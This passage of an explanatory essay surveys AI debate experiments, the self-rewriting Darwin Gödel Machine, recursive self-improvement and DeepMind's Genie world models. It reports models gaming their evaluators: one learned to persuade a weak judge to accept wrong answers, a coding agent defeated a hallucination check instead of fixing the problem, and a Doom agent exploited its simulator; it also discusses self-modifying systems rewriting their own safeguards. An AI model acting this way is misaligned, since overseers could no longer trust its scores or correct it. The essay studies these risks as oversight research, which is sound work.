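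Rocktäschel co-wrote one of the main papers testing this idea at UCL, separately from the DeepMind team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, John Hughes, not Edward, and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Over three rounds, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions.

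| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also selected the arguments most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The debate result is encouraging, because companies will probably train models to be convincing whether or not that helps people find the truth.

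But the stronger side's only advantage was access to the text. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotes, a debater could make up a different story. They also used models whose training inclined them towards honesty, so the results may not apply to deceptive ones.

Later results depend heavily on the setting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. It did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a plausible reason. In its tests on code and logic, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the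 judge actually checked the critic's claims. Three of five model pairings met both conditions.

The largest recent test with people is less favorable to debate than the 2024 figures. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and had about half of the judges start with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a real gain but still not far above a coin toss. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

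All of these experiments used debate to judge answers. Google DeepMind has since used it in training, where a model has time to learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

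In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain. Debate therefore looks useful for questions that have a right answer, but less useful for deciding whether an open-ended system should pursue a discovery at all.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

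The Darwin Gödel Machine involves a different risk because it changes its own code. Its namesake, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Clune was one of the two senior authors.

The system starts with one coding agent, which studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to produce the next version, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

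After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on problems in software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying language model stayed the same, and the gains came from better editing tools and strategies such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

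Twice on the way to the best agent, a new agent scored worse than its parent but still led to a better one. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent, instead of choosing from an archive of earlier ones, did worse, which is good evidence for the stepping-stone argument.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host computer. They also set time limits, monitored changes and recorded every agent's ancestry. They found no malicious behaviour. But in a side experiment meant to reduce hallucination, an agent raised its score by defeating the check instead of fixing the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues had already described this gap between what a designer wants and what the search rewards.

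The machine couldn't change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making improvements. A safeguard works only as long as the system can't rewrite it, so Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the system can't modify and that can halt the rest of it.

Open-ended search can also help with safety directly. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which Rocktäschel and Raileanu co-wrote, uses evolutionary search to find a language model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Training models further on the results made them more robust without reducing their general performance, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

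### What Recursive and its founders say

A 2024 position paper that Rocktäschel co-wrote lists problems that open-ended systems could have and says that a powerful system with those problems is "not one we should be striving to build". In a podcast interview while he was at DeepMind, he also discussed Rainbow Teaming in relation to language model safety.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he believes that someone will invent self-improving AI "one way or another" and that the benefits are more likely than not to outweigh the risks, so he would rather help it go well. He describes himself and his colleagues as "deeply committed to safety". His argument is reasonable, but it leaves out timing. Even if the invention is inevitable, a well-funded company can make it happen sooner and leave less time to prepare.

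Recursive's stated plans go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. According to GV, the company intends its system to automate research from idea to validation, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. If a system writes the benchmarks it is scored on, people need another way to check whether a higher score means a better system.

GV also praises the founders' "commitment to safety", but it doesn't name a test, a limit or an outside reviewer. Recursive does describe a working screen for reward hacks in its June results. The screen is valuable because it keeps reward hacks from inflating benchmark scores, but it doesn't limit what the system may do. Four of Recursive's employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, and that paper describes more concrete safeguards than these.

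### Objections to fully autonomous self-improvement

By September 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" meant that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the move towards full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as people do less of it, and they have less time to notice a mistake.

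Anthropic shares some of this concern. In June it urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, took a calmer view in Fortune's article, noting that for years developers have used each generation of models to help build the next.

Others doubt that the loop will work at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't change course when an approach had clearly failed. This fits Raileanu's doubts about open problems and Schaul's argument that a closed system needs both good feedback and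 broad enough data.

Salvaggio also reports the best evidence on the other side. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, mostly thanks to AI assistance. People were still involved in that work, so it doesn't settle whether a fully closed loop would stall. Even a loop that stopped making scientific progress could do damage, because an agent doesn't have to be brilliant to exploit a bad measure.

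*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes keeping people involved in the research because collaboration would be faster and safer while AI remains too immature to improve itself fully. That case gets weaker as AI improves, because human involvement will at some point slow the work down. Companies would then need an agreed point at which to stop or bring people back in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. One possible trigger is the share of research that AI leads, but a company could report the same figure, such as 26 percent, whether or not people still chose the tests used to decide which changes to keep.

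## The Genie world models and the team's part in them

An agent stops improving when it has little left to learn from its training environments, and AdA nearly reached that point. Building richer environments by hand is slow, so the team wanted a model that could generate them without limit. Genie learns from video how game worlds look and move, and generates new ones that a person or an agent can control.

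The internet has an enormous amount of gameplay video to learn from, but a video shows a character jumping without showing which button the player pressed. Earlier world models typically needed recordings with every action labelled, which are scarce and expensive. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a model to infer the actions from the video alone.

### How the first Genie works

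Bruce and colleagues collected public videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level. They started with 55 million clips of 16 seconds each and filtered them to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. The clips were only 160 by 90 pixels, at ten frames a second.

One of Genie's three parts, the video tokenizer, compresses each frame into about 920 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. The rest of the system can then handle video much as a language model handles text.

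The latent action model infers the player's actions, which are called "latent" because they are hidden in the video. In training, one half of the model receives all the frames so far plus the next one, and selects one of eight codes. The other half receives the earlier frames and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too few to describe a picture, so the code is most useful if it captures the main change that the earlier frames don't reveal. For example, when a character stands at the edge of a pit, the earlier frames make it easy to predict the background of the next frame but not whether the character jumps.

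The model isn't given labels for the codes, such as "jump", so players have to try them to learn what they do. But Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one image to the next.

The dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen actions. To play, a user supplies a starting image and picks an action from 0 to 7. Genie generates the next frame, the user picks another action, and so on. The starting image can be a photograph or a child's drawing, even though Genie was trained only on platform games.

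All three parts use a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, modified to make processing video practical. An ordinary transformer compares every token in a clip with every other token. Genie's transformer compares each token only with those in the same frame and those at the same position in other frames. For a clip of 16 frames, this takes about a sixteenth as many comparisons.

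### Did the inferred actions mean anything?

Bruce and colleagues measured how much the codes affected the video using PSNR, a standard score for how closely two images match. They generated the fourth frame of a clip twice, once with actions inferred from the real video and once with random actions, and compared both with the real frame:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real, inferred actions) − PSNR(real, random actions)

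If the codes had no effect, the difference would be about zero. In smaller versions of Genie, the difference was 1.91 for platform games and 2.07 for videos of robots. It fell to 1.33 and 1.65 when the action model worked from compressed tokens instead of the original pixels, probably because compression loses some information about movement.

A separate 2.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the robot videos without the commands given to the robots. It still learned consistent codes for moving an arm down, up and left, so the method isn't limited to platform games.

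The most important test for agents used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels and that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The researchers took videos of expert play and had Genie's action model label each step with a code. They trained an agent to predict the code for the expert's next action, then used a small set of examples with the real actions to learn which button each code stood for. With 200 of these examples, the agent did as well as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions.

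This is good evidence that the codes capture real actions, and it suggests a way for agents to learn from the huge supply of unlabelled video. But it doesn't support the claim that generated worlds are useful for training, because the agent learned from videos of CoinRun itself and never practised in a world Genie had made.

The paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024. The first Genie was very limited as a playable world. Its memory held 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and it generated about one frame a second, so a second of play took about ten seconds to produce.

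### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Later versions fixed much of this.

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Worlds | 2D | 3D | 3D | 3D with sound |
| Starting point | Image | Image | Text | Text or image |
| Controls | Eight inferred actions | Keyboard and mouse | Movement and text commands | Movement and text commands |
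| Speed | About 1 frame a second | Real time only at lower quality | 24 frames a second | Real time |
| Stays consistent for | Memory of 16 frames | Up to a minute | A few minutes | Up to two minutes |

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to 3D and to ordinary game controls. Its worlds included water, smoke, doors that open and characters that react to the player. The model could also remember parts of a scene that had gone out of view and redraw them when the player turned back. Most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The team also published some failures, including a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

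Genie 3 ran in real time at 720p. Real-time generation is harder than generating an ordinary video because the model can't plan ahead. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model has to take account of everything generated so far, several times a second, while the user keeps changing direction. Small errors also build up, since each new frame depends on earlier ones. Genie 3's consistency emerged from training, without the explicit 3D model that other methods store to keep a scene stable.

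Users could also change a Genie 3 world by typing, for instance to alter the weather or add a character. In one demonstration, DeepMind added a herd of deer to a ski slope, though the deer didn't move very realistically, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*.

In January 2026, Google put Genie 3 into Project Genie, a web app for adult subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) acknowledged in *Project Genie* that worlds might not follow the prompt or real physics, and that characters could be slow to respond. The app left out the typed changes and limited each world to 60 seconds. Google later extended the app to every country where it sells the plan, according to its *Get started with Project Genie*.

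*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on October 27. It is the first Genie with sound, including dialogue that changes with the scene. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how it also works with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's language models. If a user asks for a complicated event, Gemini breaks it into steps, monitors the world as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user interferes. Genie 4 went to selected testers first. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on November 18, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026).

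### Does Genie 4 last twice as long as Genie 3?

Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. The implied one-minute limit for Genie 3 seems to contradict Parker-Holder and Fruchter, who said that its worlds stayed largely consistent for "several minutes".

"Double" probably refers to one of two other one-minute figures for Genie 3. Project Genie limited worlds to 60 seconds, and the research version's visual memory went back as far as a minute. Memory is different from duration, because a world could run smoothly for three minutes and still fail to correctly reproduce a house that the player last saw two minutes ago.

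The 60-second cap is the more natural comparison, since Gangwar was describing a limit on how long a scene holds together. Either way, the figures suggest that subscribers can expect longer worlds than before, but they don't show that Genie 4's worlds last longer than those of the research version of Genie 3.

### Who built Genie

The first Genie was largely the Open-Endedness team's work. Edwards, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel came up with the concept, and they led the project with Bruce. Five of the nine core contributors (Dennis, Hughes, Mavalankar, Parker-Holder and Shi) also co-wrote the position paper. Rocktäschel is listed last, as senior researchers usually are, but the paper also marks him as one of six equal contributors.

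Genie 2 involved more of DeepMind, including the Generalist Agents team, under Vlad Mnih, and the team behind the SIMA agent. Parker-Holder led the project, with Stephen Spencer as technical lead. Rocktäschel, Satinder Singh and Adrian Bolton coordinated, managed and advised it.

By Genie 3, the team's share was much smaller. a16z's *Google DeepMind Lead Researchers on Genie 3 the Future of World Building* names Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter, a research director at DeepMind, as co-leads. The announcement credits 23 people with the key research and engineering. Parker-Holder co-wrote both the position paper and the first Genie paper, and none of the other 22 co-wrote either. Rocktäschel is one of 11 people thanked for guidance.

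Rocktäschel had left well before Genie 4 came out. Of the three people who signed its announcement, Raia Hadsell had advised on the earlier versions and Diego Rivas is a product manager. None of the three wrote the position paper or the first Genie paper. The people who announce a model aren't necessarily the ones who built it, so this is weak evidence of how much the Open-Endedness team contributed.

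### Do agents improve by training in Genie's worlds?

Most of the published evidence shows agents acting in generated worlds, which is a much weaker result than agents improving because they trained there.

The main agent is SIMA, which DeepMind built to follow plain-language instructions in 3D games using a keyboard and mouse. In one Genie 2 demonstration, the researchers generated a forest with two houses and told SIMA to open the blue door, then the red one. SIMA could do both, although it had never seen that world. The researchers also used SIMA to test Genie 2, sending it behind a house to check whether the model could generate a plausible back.

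Parker-Holder and Fruchter also tested a later version of SIMA in worlds generated by Genie 3. Because these worlds lasted longer, the agent could pursue goals that took more steps. Genie 3 received only the agent's movements, not its goal, so it couldn't simply generate the intended outcome. They described this as a test of whether the worlds were compatible with future training, and didn't report that SIMA improved.

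Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. The agent first learns from human play and then practises on its own. Gemini sets it a task and estimates how well it did, and later versions of the agent train on the recorded attempts. Google DeepMind said it had also used this process in newly generated Genie worlds, which makes SIMA 2 the best evidence so far that an agent can learn from them.

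The most important result would be evidence that skills learned in Genie worlds transfer to other games. Researchers could train two copies of an agent for the same amount of time, one in ordinary games and the other in a mixture of ordinary games and Genie worlds, and then test both in games that neither had seen. If the second copy did better, the generated worlds would have added something the existing games lacked. Testing only in more Genie worlds would be less convincing, because an agent could do well there by learning Genie's quirks.

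This is a risk with world models. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the game Doom. At first, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting, which didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation less predictable.

### Are world models a key step towards AGI?

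Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they could give agents an "unlimited curriculum" of environments. Fruchter also thinks training general-purpose agents will matter more than games or education, according to Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*.

This argument is more convincing if AGI has to work in homes and factories, because agents will then need a lot of physical experience. That experience is much cheaper to get in simulation, where falling down a staircase doesn't damage a robot. The argument is weaker for purely intellectual work, since OpenAI's models solved hard mathematical problems by reasoning in text, without exploring 3D worlds.

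Google made the same argument for Genie 4, saying that "truer-to-life" environments would bring agents closer to working in the physical world. Eric Hal Schwartz was sceptical in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, arguing that creating a convincing fake world doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. That's true, but a simulator can be useful for training without understanding anything, as long as it is right about the things the agent will rely on.

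Genie 3 sometimes showed people walking backwards, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025). It also couldn't reliably simulate several independent agents interacting, which a delivery robot on a busy pavement would need. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can still drift over time, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026). This drift might not matter to an agent if a castle gains an extra tower, but it would if a staircase changes height.

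Genie 3's lead researchers told TechTalks that a simulation can't guarantee an agent will behave well in the real world, but it can show that an agent is unreliable if the agent fails there. Looking for failures is a sensible use of an imperfect simulator, especially for rare or dangerous situations, but someone has to check each failure because the simulation may have caused it. For example, a robot might collide with a person only because the simulation made the person suddenly slide backwards.

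The length of time a world lasts is a more ordinary limit. Two minutes is enough to open a door or find a room, but not to cook a meal or repair a machine. Genie's worlds have quickly come to last longer, and I expect that to continue if computing gets cheaper.

Computing is also the main obstacle to training agents at scale. DeepMind linked Project Genie's 60-second cap to the cost of generating worlds in real time and the dedicated hardware each session needs, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*. Agents that learn by trial and error can need billions of frames of experience. At 24 frames a second, a single session would take about 482 days to produce one billion frames. A thousand sessions running at once could do it in about half a day, but they would need a thousand sets of hardware. Conventional game simulators can run much faster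 than real time, so they will probably remain the better choice where a suitable one already exists.

Genie generates pictures and sound but no reward, so even free and accurate worlds wouldn't be a curriculum on their own. Something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded, for example by opening the right door. SIMA 2 uses Gemini for this, which brings back Schaul's problem of reliable feedback.

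An open-ended system also needs a way to choose which worlds to generate. A thousand random worlds might be too easy, too hard or unrelated to one another. The position paper's reasoning also implies that a Genie model trained once on a fixed set of videos isn't open-ended. It could become part of an open-ended system if another model used it to build an automatic curriculum. Genie 4's pairing with Gemini is a possible starting point because Gemini already directs events as they happen. However, it currently does this to carry out a user's request, not to teach an agent.

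### Release safeguards

Google DeepMind kept the first Genie model and its training data private. It gave a small group of academics and creators access to Genie 3 before opening it to subscribers. According to Particle.news, Project Genie blocks explicit content and recognisable copyrighted material. Gangwar reports that everything Genie 4 generates carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

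These measures cover what people might make and share, but not what an agent might learn from practising in generated worlds. For example, it might learn a habit that is harmless in a simulation with faulty physics but dangerous in a real kitchen. Developers would have to catch such habits by testing the agent outside Genie before letting it work around people.
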